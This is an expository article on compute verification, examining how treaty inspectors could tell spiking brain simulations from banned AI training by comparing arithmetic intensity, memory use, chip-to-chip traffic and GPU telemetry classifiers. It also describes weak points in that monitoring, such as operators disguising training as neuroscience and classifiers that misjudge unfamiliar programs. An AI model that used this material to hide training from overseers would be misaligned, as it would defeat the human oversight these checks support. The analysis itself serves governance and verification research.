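# Telling Neural Simulation from AI Training on Monitored Hardware

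## Why a monitor would have to tell a brain simulation from AI training

Compute verification is the branch of AI governance that checks how people use AI chips. Several proposals would cap the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI system, and rival states that accept such a cap will want evidence that the others keep to it. But a graphics processor (GPU) does arithmetic in bulk, and the same one can train a language model or simulate the nervous system of a fruit fly. If a rule forbids large training runs and leaves brain simulation legal, a monitor has to be able to tell the two apart.

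The operator is the party that runs the chips, and the verifier is the party that checks them without trusting the operator's word. They may disagree about the workload, which is a program as it runs on a chip, with its pattern of arithmetic, memory use and communication.

### A cap on training and its definitions

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a complete draft treaty, with commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, and they concede that the political will to adopt the treaty does not exist today. The draft is still a useful example because it includes definitions and numbers, which most proposals lack.

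The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the operator must hand over the training code and data beforehand, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. For further training of models that predate the treaty, the ban starts at 10^23. All these limits are below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model.

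A second rule requires any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. A group can exceed the limit on speed or on memory, where the limit is 1,280 gigabytes. The draft's list of examples ends with "every supercomputer". An operator running a large brain simulation would therefore be under inspection from the start, even if nobody suspected AI training.

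Would the simulation itself count as training? Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". So two things must hold: the program is an AI, and something is optimizing its parameters. Their definition of AI is a wide one, a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, among others, and they admit that it is possibly too broad, since it ought to leave out spellcheckers. A brain simulation that worked well enough to be interesting might well satisfy it. The second condition does more to protect the simulator. A simulation whose connections stay fixed optimizes nothing, however much arithmetic it consumes. (Simulations whose connections change with activity are a harder case, and a later section takes them up.)

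The draft treaty allows non-AI uses of the chips in principle, but its conditions are rather severe in practice. According to the commentary, monitored data centres should be able to carry on with non-AI work. It also mentions military and intelligence facilities whose computing may have nothing to do with AI, but even there, verifiers would have to satisfy themselves that no dangerous AI work was going on. The treaty's technical body may also grant exemptions from the training limits. The draft names safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and leaves room for others, but it does not list brain simulation. If the technical body judges that its methods cannot give enough assurance about some hardware, the operator must switch that hardware off, even if it is only running a brain simulation.

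Brain emulation might not stay legal under this treaty either. In their notes on restricted research, Scher and colleagues list connectomics (mapping a brain's wiring) and brain-inspired AI among the fields the parties might later restrict if work there seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

Governments have so far attached duties to AI models instead. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10^23 FLOP as a rough threshold for calling a model general-purpose. These thresholds don't apply to a brain simulation that produces no such model.

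The European way of counting includes computation that changes no weights, such as generating synthetic data that the model will learn from. An inspector might correctly report that a cluster was only running a finished model, yet that work might still count toward a model's training compute.

### Training, inference and spiking simulation

A neural network in the AI sense is a long chain of multiplications whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient-based training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a measured error. Each step has three phases. In the forward pass, the network computes outputs for a batch of examples, such as guesses at the next word in passages of text, and the program measures how wrong they are. In the backward pass, the program works back through the network to compute the gradients, which describe how the error would change if each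 weight changed slightly. In the optimizer update, the program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Training repeats these phases on one batch after another, a great many times.

Inference is the forward pass alone, with the weights left as they are. When a chatbot answers a question, its chips are doing inference.

Unlike AI training, a spiking simulation advances a population of model neurons through time in small steps. In the simplest common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, each cell has one voltage, which rises when input arrives and otherwise leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell emits a brief pulse (a spike), its voltage resets, and the program delivers the spike to every neuron the cell connects to. More elaborate models divide each neuron into several compartments or track its ion channels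 separately. These simulations have no target, error measure or backward pass unless somebody adds one.

A brain emulation is a simulation meant to reproduce the function of a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an emulation must match the brain's outputs because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's counterexample is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This distinction is fundamental to neuroscience but much less useful to a verifier, because chips that update model neurons and deliver spikes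 may behave in much the same way whether the wiring came from a scanned brain or a random number generator. Enforcing a law that permitted emulations but banned other large simulations would require inspectors to look at the data.

### How large the simulations are

Existing simulations are mostly small. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built the best-known whole-brain example, a model of the adult fruit fly with over 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections taken from an electron-microscope map of a real fly. They fitted a single free parameter, the overall strength of a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, report that the model agreed with 91% of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming. A single GPU can simulate a nervous system of that size, so a fly laboratory would never come near the treaty's 16-chip threshold.

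In mammals, researchers have modelled parts of the brain. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in detail, with 14.2 billion synapses, and the Allen Institute for Brain Science modelled a patch of mouse visual cortex with about 230,000 neurons, most of them simplified. Other groups have run simulations approaching the size of the human brain on large GPU clusters, but these are feasibility tests with simplified biology and do not reproduce any particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues rate the surveyed models on ten dimensions, and none scores highly on all ten.

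By one estimate, simulating a whole mouse brain would take about 0.1 petaFLOP (10^14 operations) for each second of simulated time, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One H100 can nominally do roughly ten times that much arithmetic in a second, but the memory would fill between 13 and 25 H100s. Under the treaty's definitions, a mouse-brain simulation could therefore bring its operator under monitoring because of its memory needs, even while most of the chips' arithmetic capacity lay idle.

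If each neuron needed the same computation and memory in humans, which is a crude assumption, simulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 10^17 operations per simulated second and the memory of roughly 16,000 to 32,000 H100s. A machine that large could also train a very capable AI.

### Three questions for the verifier

Discussions of monitoring tend to run together three questions which need different evidence and which a brain simulation can fail separately.

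Scher and colleagues propose that verifiers first determine whether chips are running existing AIs or training new ones. A brain simulation does neither, but a method built to sort workloads into those two categories will still put it in one of them, and nobody can know which without trying it. Properly determining whether a workload is training requires workload classification, which means inferring a workload's type from measurements without reading its code or data.

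An operator can first declare what a chip is running, and the verifier can then check for departures from that declaration. The draft treaty provides for declarations and for rerunning declared work to confirm them. This approach suits unusual programs because the verifier doesn't need a general theory of what brain simulations look like, only a reliable way to compare this one with its description. A perfect match shows only that the operator told the truth, so someone must also examine the declared program and decide whether it is lawful.

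The most modest question, and perhaps the easiest to answer, is how much computation ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the amount of computing resources and their division between training and inference among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. It also warns that meters fitted to existing hardware to record a chip's energy use and communication cannot verify the computation inside.

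A count of operations might be enough to tell a small simulation from AI training. At 10^14 operations per simulated second, a mouse brain simulation would reach the treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 after about three years of simulated life, which is longer than most mice live. A human brain simulation, on the same crude assumption as before, would pass 10^22 within a day of simulated time and 10^24 in about three months. At that scale, the number of operations no longer distinguishes the simulation from a banned training run.

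Verifiers may also know the number of chips and the hours they ran better than the operations they performed. A simulation limited by memory leaves much of the arithmetic capacity unused, but from chip-hours alone a verifier can compute only how many operations the machine could have performed. At full nominal speed, 16,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 18 hours. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at half their peak rate in a low-precision number format, could complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. A verifier who relied on capacity would therefore have grounds to suspect even a mouse brain simulation on 16 H100s after about a week.

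### Two ways to be wrong

The verifier can miss a training run, or raise a false alarm over a lawful simulation.

Missing a training run defeats the purpose of the cap. This risk is larger than the rarity of brain simulation suggests, because if verifiers exempted every run labeled as neuroscience, some operators would give their AI training that label.

A false alarm can stop legitimate research, expose private data to foreign inspectors and start a groundless dispute between states that already distrust each other. The draft treaty raises the stakes by defining unauthorized AI development over its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Harm could also come without an alarm. The technical body may restrict the bandwidth between chips so that they can run inference but not large-scale training. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips as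 the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, so such a restriction could cripple a large brain simulation even if nobody disputed that it was lawful.

With any given test, the verifier usually has to trade missed violations against false alarms. When violations are rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one workload in a thousand is a forbidden training run, and that a test catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Among 100,000 workloads, it would flag 99 of the 100 violations and 999 innocent programs, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. Inspectors could tolerate this if alarms were easy to follow up, but the draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, though verifiers at declared facilities would have other ways to ask questions.

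Even that 1% is unreliable for brain simulations. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and their programs would be a tiny fraction of what runs in monitored data centres. A test could flag every one of them and still have a very low false-alarm rate overall. The rate that matters to people running brain simulations is the one for spiking simulations, which a verifier can measure only by running the test on them.

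## What a spiking simulation and a training run each do on a chip

Workload classification relies on a program's effects on the hardware, such as how busy the arithmetic units are, how much data moves to and from memory, and what the chips send one another. Ordinary spiking simulations and AI training runs differ in all of these, because a simulator spends most of its time looking up connections and a training run spends most of its time multiplying matrices.

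### One time step of a spiking simulator

A time step often covers just 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, and the simulator repeats the same work in every step. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four phases: update, collocate, communicate and deliver. The names come from NEST, a widely used simulator for large networks of simple neurons. The paper's test case is the cortical microcircuit, a model of the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses.

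In the update phase, the program advances every neuron's equation. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the equation is

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t)

where V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V_rest its resting value, I(t) the incoming current, R the resistance of the membrane, and τ the time constant, which determines how quickly the voltage leaks away. If the current stays constant during a step of length Δt, the equation has an exact solution:

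V(t + Δt) = V_rest + a·(V(t) − V_rest) + (1 − a)·R·I(t), with a = e^(−Δt/τ)

The factor a is constant, so the program computes it once. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a step of 0.1 milliseconds, a is about 0.99, so the voltage of a neuron without input moves about 1% closer to its resting value in each step. The update takes only a few multiplications and additions. The program then records a spike for each neuron that has crossed its threshold, resets its voltage and usually holds it there for a couple of milliseconds.

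Few neurons fire in each step. In the microcircuit they fire 3.2 times a second on average, so a step of 0.1 milliseconds produces about 25 spikes among 77,169 neurons. The collocate phase packs those neurons' identity numbers into short lists, and the chips exchange the lists in the communicate phase. Because a spike takes time to travel, the chips can work independently for as long as the shortest delay in the network. In the microcircuit this delay is a single step, so the chips must exchange spikes after every step.

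The deliver phase turns the lists into input for other neurons. For each identity number, the program looks up where it has stored that neuron's outgoing synapses. It reads each synapse's target, weight and delay, and adds the weight to the target's input for the time step when the spike is due to arrive. The program stores this input in each neuron's ring buffer, a row of slots for future time steps that it reuses in a circle. In a ring of 60 slots numbered from 0, a spike that leaves at slot 50 with a delay of 15 steps goes into slot 5. When the simulation reaches slot 5, the update phase reads the total there and clears it.

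Each neuron in the microcircuit has on average 3,880 outgoing synapses, so 25 spikes cause about 96,000 of these additions, which use about 0.03% of the network's synapses. The synapses used depend on which neurons fired, and the targets are scattered across memory.

### One training step

In a language model with 7 billion weights, most of the weights are in large matrices, with one or more matrices per layer. The program represents a batch of tokens (words or fragments of words) as a matrix X, with one row of numbers for each token. In the forward pass, a layer with the weight matrix W computes Y = XW. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so the forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token.

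At each layer of the backward pass, the program starts with a matrix G that describes how the error would change if each entry of Y changed slightly. It then computes two products: XᵀG, which is the gradient for the layer's weights, and GWᵀ, which is passed to the layer below. The forward pass computes only one product per layer, so the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. The whole step takes about six operations per weight per token, or 1.7 × 10^17 operations for a batch of 4 million tokens.

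A training run spreads that work over many chips. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, every chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips must then average their gradients to keep the copies identical. Larger runs also split the model between chips, which adds traffic during the forward and backward passes.

The optimizer update comes last. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It moves the weight by an amount proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second. This takes roughly a dozen operations per weight, and the program goes through the weights in order.

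Such a step would take about 1.6 seconds on 256 H100s that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of their rated speed.

### Arithmetic, memory and number formats

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Every chip has a balance point, which is its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth. A program whose intensity is below this point leaves arithmetic units waiting for data. Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so its balance point is about 295 operations per byte.

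If delivering a spike to one synapse takes 2 operations and moves 8 bytes, the arithmetic intensity is 0.25 operations per byte. At that intensity, the H100's memory can supply data for about 0.84 trillion operations a second, less than a thousandth of the chip's rated speed. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 16-bit format takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or 137 billion. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves 3 × 2 × 4,096² bytes, or 101 million. The intensity is about 1,365 operations per byte, more than four times the balance point and over 5,000 times the figure for the synapse.

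The figure of 0.25 overstates the simulator's operations per byte. Schöfmann and colleagues store each synapse in 7 bytes (4 for the weight, 1 for the delay and 2 for the target), and the program must also read and rewrite a 4-byte slot in the ring buffer. That makes 15 bytes for a single addition, or 0.07 operations per byte. The ratio is even lower on GPUs, because they fetch memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes and a scattered 4-byte access wastes most of the block. The matrix figure is also too high, because it assumes that each matrix crosses the memory interface only once, but well-written GPU code can get fairly close to that.

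Most of an AI chip's rated speed comes from matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single instruction. Ordinary spike delivery can't make use of them. Schöfmann and colleagues ran the microcircuit on Graphcore's IPU, an AI processor with fast memory beside each of its 1,472 cores. Even there, they couldn't use vector instructions for delivery, because each addition goes to an address that depends on the spike. Delivery took the most time of the four phases, and the neuron updates, which contain most of the recognisable mathematics, took the least.

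Some steps in training are also memory-bound. The optimizer performs about a dozen operations per weight while moving about 30 bytes, so its arithmetic intensity is close to that of a synaptic event, although it reads memory in order and finishes quickly. A chatbot generating text for a single user performs about one operation per byte, because it reads each 2-byte weight for one multiplication and one addition. Low arithmetic intensity is therefore far from proof of a brain simulation, and the next section explains how it fails as a test when used alone.

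AI training and spiking simulations usually use different number formats, more from habit than necessity. AI training mostly uses 16-bit numbers for its matrix products, sometimes 8-bit, and often keeps a more precise copy of the weights for the optimizer. Spiking simulators usually work in 32-bit or 64-bit formats. But when Schöfmann and colleagues tried 16-bit synaptic weights, the simulation still passed the standard checks on firing rates, the irregularity of spikes and the correlations between neurons. The change saved memory but didn't make the simulation faster, because their delivery code handles spikes one at a time in 32-bit words. A verifier who finds heavy 64-bit arithmetic therefore has some reason to doubt that the chips are training a modern AI system, but can conclude very little from finding 16-bit numbers.

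### Traffic between chips and rhythm over time

One million neurons firing at 5 Hz produce 5 million spikes a second. If each spike is identified by a 4-byte number, a chip that holds those neurons has to send 20 megabytes per simulated second. A 7-billion-weight model has 14 gigabytes of gradients in 16-bit format. A common way to average gradients across chips is a ring all-reduce, in which each chip passes portions of the gradients to its neighbour. Every chip sends nearly twice the size of the gradients, about 28 gigabytes, in each training step.

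A million neurons is close to what one chip can hold. In *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023), a test network of that size with 10,000 connections per neuron ran out of GPU memory. At 7 bytes each, the connections alone would take 70 gigabytes.

The 20 megabytes understate the traffic in a large simulation, however, because a spike has to reach every chip that holds one of its targets. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran NEST GPU, the GPU version of NEST, on up to 1,024 Nvidia A100s. Each GPU held 225,000 neurons that fired about 8 times a second, so at 4 bytes a spike it had only about 7 megabytes to send per simulated second. But each neuron had 11,250 inputs from randomly chosen neurons, and so had targets on nearly every GPU. Each GPU therefore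 had to receive almost every spike in the network, or about 7.4 gigabytes per simulated second. That is within a factor of four of what our imaginary training run sends per step, and a verifier who measured only the volume of traffic could easily confuse the two.

The size and number of the messages distinguish the workloads better. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons, as many as in the human brain, and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The average message was 357 bytes, and the average process had about 19,000 others to send to. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so these messages would use about 4% of the available bandwidth if sent individually. Gradient averaging in a training run instead moves long, continuous blocks of data between a few partners.

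Good engineering narrows this difference as well. Feng and colleagues bundle messages that are heading the same way. Spikes in their model take 76 steps on average to arrive, so the program can also send many of them early, while the processors do other work. This improved the performance of the whole simulation by 59% to 262% over standard communication routines. It also makes the packets on the cables larger, and their timing follows the biology less closely.

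A simulation step is also much shorter than a training step. On a single consumer GPU, the fastest published run of the microcircuit took about 27 microseconds per step. If an instrument took ten readings a second, each reading would average over about 3,700 of these steps, but the 1.6-second training step above would span about sixteen readings. Measurements too slow to resolve a simulator's loop can therefore still show the phases of training. They can also show changes in the simulated network's activity, since more spikes mean more work. A model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex took Golosio and colleagues an average of 15 seconds per simulated second, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds across ten runs that differed only in their random seeds. Before a simulation can run, the program must also build the network, which took 55 seconds for the macaque model.

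### Measured speed and energy

The cortical microcircuit has become the standard benchmark for spiking simulators. Senk and colleagues review its history in *Constructive community race* (2025) and find that computing time and energy per synaptic event (the delivery of one spike to one target) both fell by two orders of magnitude as research groups competed. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), Rhodes and colleagues reported reaching real time, meaning one second of computing per simulated second, on SpiNNaker, a machine built for spiking networks. GPUs later reached real time too, and Kurth and colleagues showed in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) that the NEST simulator could run faster than real time on ordinary processors.

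These are the results that Schöfmann and colleagues compiled, with their own in the last row:

| Simulator | Hardware | Seconds of computing per simulated second | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 12 boards of 48 chips | 1.00 | 0.601 |
| NEST | 2 nodes with 2 AMD processors each | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| NEST GPU | 1 Nvidia RTX 4090 | 0.38 | 0.104 |
| GeNN | 1 Nvidia RTX 4090 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
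| neuroAIx | 35 boards with reprogrammable chips | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| Schöfmann and colleagues | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | 0.013 |

(GeNN is a simulator that generates GPU code for each model. The energy figures are only roughly comparable, since some cover the processor alone and others include the board or the whole system.)

The GeNN run shows how little arithmetic these programs do. The microcircuit produces about 960 million synaptic events per simulated second, and at the speed of this run the RTX 4090 handled about 3.5 billion per second of real time. Even with a liberal allowance for neuron updates, the total is less than 40 billion operations a second, or roughly 0.05% of the card's rated 80 trillion. Yet the reported energy implies a power draw of around 260 watts, more than half of the card's 450-watt rating, so a verifier can't assume that a chip doing little arithmetic will draw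 little power.

Adding chips can make a simulation slower. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of IPUs from four to eight, the simulation slowed from 22.7 times real time to 15.6 times at best, because the longer communication paths added more time than the extra processors saved. An operator with a small network therefore has little reason to spread it over a large cluster.

Larger networks run on clusters because they need the memory. Golosio and colleagues put each of the 32 areas in the macaque model on its own V100 GPU, because one GPU couldn't hold more. The complete model had 4.1 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. They say that sending spikes between nodes is the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons, on both GPUs and conventional processors. Their largest simulation, on 1,024 GPUs, had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses.

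By extrapolating from these measurements, they estimate that JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer (one that can perform at least 10^18 operations a second), could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as the human cortex. The paper offers only this extrapolation, but a Romanian news article of January 2026, HotNews.ro's *Cercetătorii se pregătesc să simuleze creierul uman într-un supercomputer*, credited the team with showing that a network of this size could run on JUPITER.

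According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), JUPITER has 23,536 Nvidia GH200 superchips, each with 96 gigabytes of GPU memory. Dividing the network among them gives about 850,000 neurons per GPU, close to the million in the example above. If each neuron fired at 5 Hz and had 5,000 random connections, each GPU would have to receive up to 85 gigabytes of spikes per simulated second. With one 200-gigabit link per GPU, that could take more than three seconds. Wiring in real cortex is mostly local, so a simulator could cut this traffic considerably by placing neighbouring neurons on the same chip.

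The exascale run that Feng and colleagues did complete used no GPUs, since LineShine consists of ARM processors. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier record run on Japan's K computer, in which a network of 1.86 billion neurons took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second. CerebroSim simulated 46 times as many neurons and sustained 24.44 × 10^15 operations a second, only about 1.1% of the rated 64-bit speed of the nodes it occupied. Feng and colleagues describe spike delivery as limited mainly by memory, with little computation for each access.

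With utilization this low, an estimate of operations from chip-hours and rated speed would be far too high. At its measured rate, CerebroSim would take almost five days to reach the draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 operations, and about 16 months to reach 10^24. At the machine's rated speed, it would pass 10^24 in just over five days.

### Where the contrast weakens

All the simulations so far use simple neurons with one voltage each. A detailed model divides the branching cell into many compartments. Each compartment exchanges current with its neighbours and contains ion channels with their own equations, and at every step the program solves a set of linear equations for each cell. The program therefore spends more of its time on arithmetic with data that it can store in an orderly way. In *CoreNEURON* (2019), Kumbhar and colleagues present a faster engine for NEURON, the standard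 simulator for such models. They rearranged the data so that vector instructions could read neighbouring values together, and saw the largest gains in models where channels and synapses took up most of the computing time.

Even so, simulating a detailed neuron doesn't resemble computing a matrix product. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) used a mathematical model of an Intel server processor to predict the performance of three types of neuron simulation. Memory bandwidth was very likely to be the limit when all the processor's threads were in use. This prediction was for a conventional processor. An H100 has far more bandwidth, but it also has far more arithmetic capacity to keep supplied with data.

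The best evidence on detailed neurons at scale comes from a 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex. Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues ran 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses on 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model tracked ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each cell, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. The technology news site GeekWire reported that one simulated second took up to 32 seconds to compute. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the project, told the site that the simulation showed the approach was technically feasible, but that a biologically realistic model would need much more data.

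Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 operations a second for this run. Each Fugaku node is rated at about 3.4 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so the simulation used about 1.5% of the available arithmetic capacity. That is not much more than CerebroSim used with its far simpler neurons.

At 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku took up to 2.3 × 10^17 operations per simulated second, some 2,000 times the earlier estimate for a whole mouse brain. At that rate, a simulation would reach 10^22 operations after about 12 hours of simulated time, or 16 days of computing, instead of three simulated years. Both figures are rough, but they differ so much that a verifier can't assume mouse-scale simulations fall safely below the threshold. Whether they do depends on how much biological detail the researchers include.

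A spiking simulation can also keep matrix units busy. Storing 100 trillion synapses takes a lot of memory, but the connections in CerebroSim are random and never change. Feng and colleagues therefore developed a method that stores no synapses and instead regenerates each neuron's connections from a fixed random seed whenever it fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. LineShine's matrix units generate the random numbers by multiplying 8-bit integers to scramble the bits. A verifier who treated heavy use of matrix units as a sign of AI would be wrong about this program, because its 8-bit products don't involve a neural network's weights.

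Simulators written in machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX are harder to tell apart from AI because they call the same library routines that AI developers use. BindsNET, a spiking simulator built on PyTorch, can store the connections between two groups of neurons as a full matrix, with zeros where there is no synapse. To deliver spikes, it multiplies this matrix by a list of ones and zeros that records which neurons fired. Some JAX simulators can also compute gradients to fit neuron models to recordings.

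Storing the full matrix is wasteful for a large, sparse network. The microcircuit's 77,169 neurons would need a matrix of 6 billion entries, or 12 gigabytes in 16-bit format, and even an H100 would take about 3.6 milliseconds to read it. Each step covers only 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, so the simulation would run at least 36 times slower than real time. GeNN runs nearly four times faster than real time on a consumer card. Researchers who want speed at this scale have good reason to avoid the full matrix, but its convenience may well be worth it for small networks or densely connected areas.

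When the program simulates one network at a time, this kind of product still performs only one operation per byte, far below the H100's balance point. But researchers often want to run many copies of the network with the same connections and different inputs. The program can then read the matrix once and apply it to all the copies, so the arithmetic intensity rises in proportion to the number of copies and reaches the balance point at about 300. On the chip, the simulation then looks much like the forward pass of an AI model, though it still has no backward pass, gradient exchange or optimizer update.

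## Classifying workloads from the chip's own telemetry

Telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself, is the easiest evidence about a workload to collect. Data-centre GPUs report their power draw, temperature and memory use while they run, and operators already monitor these figures to keep their machines healthy. A verifier could pass the same readings to a classifier, a program trained on labelled recordings to distinguish kinds of work. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a classifier on a spiking simulation, so its likely output has to be inferred from its results on other programs.

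### Recognising programs on supercomputers

Supercomputer centres worked on this problem because a few users were abusing the machines. In 2014, some researchers mined digital currency on a supercomputer belonging to the US National Science Foundation. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, connected one sensor to the electricity supply of a rack of 36 computers and ran 12 scientific benchmark programs 50 times each. They trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, to identify individual programs from the current alone. At best, 97% of its identifications were correct and it found 95% of the runs it was looking for. The experiments took place between 2015 and 2017 on ordinary processors, and nobody tried to disguise a program.

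*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) applied the idea to GPUs, using recordings of more than 3,000 workloads. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that classifiers trained on these recordings told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy.

In both cases the classifier was built from recordings of the same programs it was tested on. That is often good enough for a supercomputer centre. Copos and Peisert note that at many centres 10 to 50 applications make up 60% to 80% of the work, so staff could keep recordings of each one, including a popular brain simulator. But a verifier also has to judge programs that nobody has recorded, and for those it can only try to determine the category.

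Those categories are blurry. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grouped programs from graph analysis, physics and machine learning by how heavily they used the processors and memory of an Nvidia A100, in order to manage power consumption. The memory-intensive group included searches through large graphs, which are a fair stand-in for spike delivery because both follow lists of connections to scattered places in memory. It also included a scaled-down training run of the 7-billion-weight language model LLaMA2.

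A program's group also depended on its input. PageRank, which ranks the nodes of a graph, counted as compute-intensive on one graph but not on another. A spiking simulator might likewise change groups when its user loads a different wiring diagram.

### What cloud providers can already see

A cloud company that rents chips to an operator is well placed to act as verifier. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and compared the privacy policies of several. Providers know what hardware each customer has rented and for how long, because they bill for it. They record power consumption and network traffic to keep their clusters working, and some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data.

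Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to stand out by occupying tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate of arithmetic, exchanging data between chips in regular patterns, and having little traffic with the outside world. A human-scale brain simulation would share at least two of these features, because it would need a similar number of chips for its memory and would have no users to answer. Low outside traffic can therefore distinguish training from a chatbot service, but not from a simulation. To tell training from simulation, a provider would have to rely on the rate of arithmetic and the pattern of communication, which many providers can observe only indirectly.

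They also doubt that published classifiers would be as accurate in a working data centre. Researchers mostly produced the recordings themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, with more uniform software than customers use. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm sends a report to a regulator. They therefore suggest that providers ask large customers what they intend to run, check the answer with a classifier, and investigate further when the classifier is unsure. This would suit neuroscientists fairly well, since there are few enough of them that a provider could question them about their work.

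### Nine counters and two questions

The most thorough test of detecting AI training from telemetry is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). (Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the draft treaty was written.) They read nine counters once a second from Nvidia GPUs: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the link between a GPU and its host computer. Reading these counters doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas a profiler that collects more detailed ones can make a program take 13 to 54 times as long.

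The method cuts the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and computes 166 numbers, called features, from each. Most are ordinary statistics such as the mean, the spread and the percentiles, with 13 for each counter. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier. The rest include the growth in memory use, the share of time spent idle, and the strength of any regular rhythm in the power draw.

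A random forest of 400 trees classifies the workload from these features. The version intended for use has two stages. The first determines whether the work is machine learning, using every feature, including absolute levels of power and memory. If it is, the second determines whether the work is training or inference. This stage excludes absolute levels and uses the shape and rhythm of the signals, so that it doesn't overfit to particular chips and models.

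Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, which took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them in disguise), 352 were inference, and 185 were something other than machine learning. The paper gives the number of distinct non-machine-learning workloads as 19 in one place and 16 in another, and neither figure fits its stated total of 162 workloads. The 185 runs consist of:

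- 65 of scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulations (which track particles that attract one another);
- 36 of cryptocurrency mining;
- 36 of rendering or video processing;
- 34 of a GPU doing nothing;
- 14 of miscellaneous work.

The paper names no spiking simulation among them.

The classifier correctly identified whether a window contained AI training 98.2% of the time on runs it hadn't learned from. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. A monitor that scored a 30-second window every 15 seconds would score each chip 5,760 times a day, which would produce about 176 false alarms on a chip that did no training. Combining many windows into one verdict would help if the errors were random. But if they came mostly from a few kinds of program, those programs would keep triggering false alarms day after day. The paper doesn't break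 the 3.06% down by program, so it's unclear which is the case.

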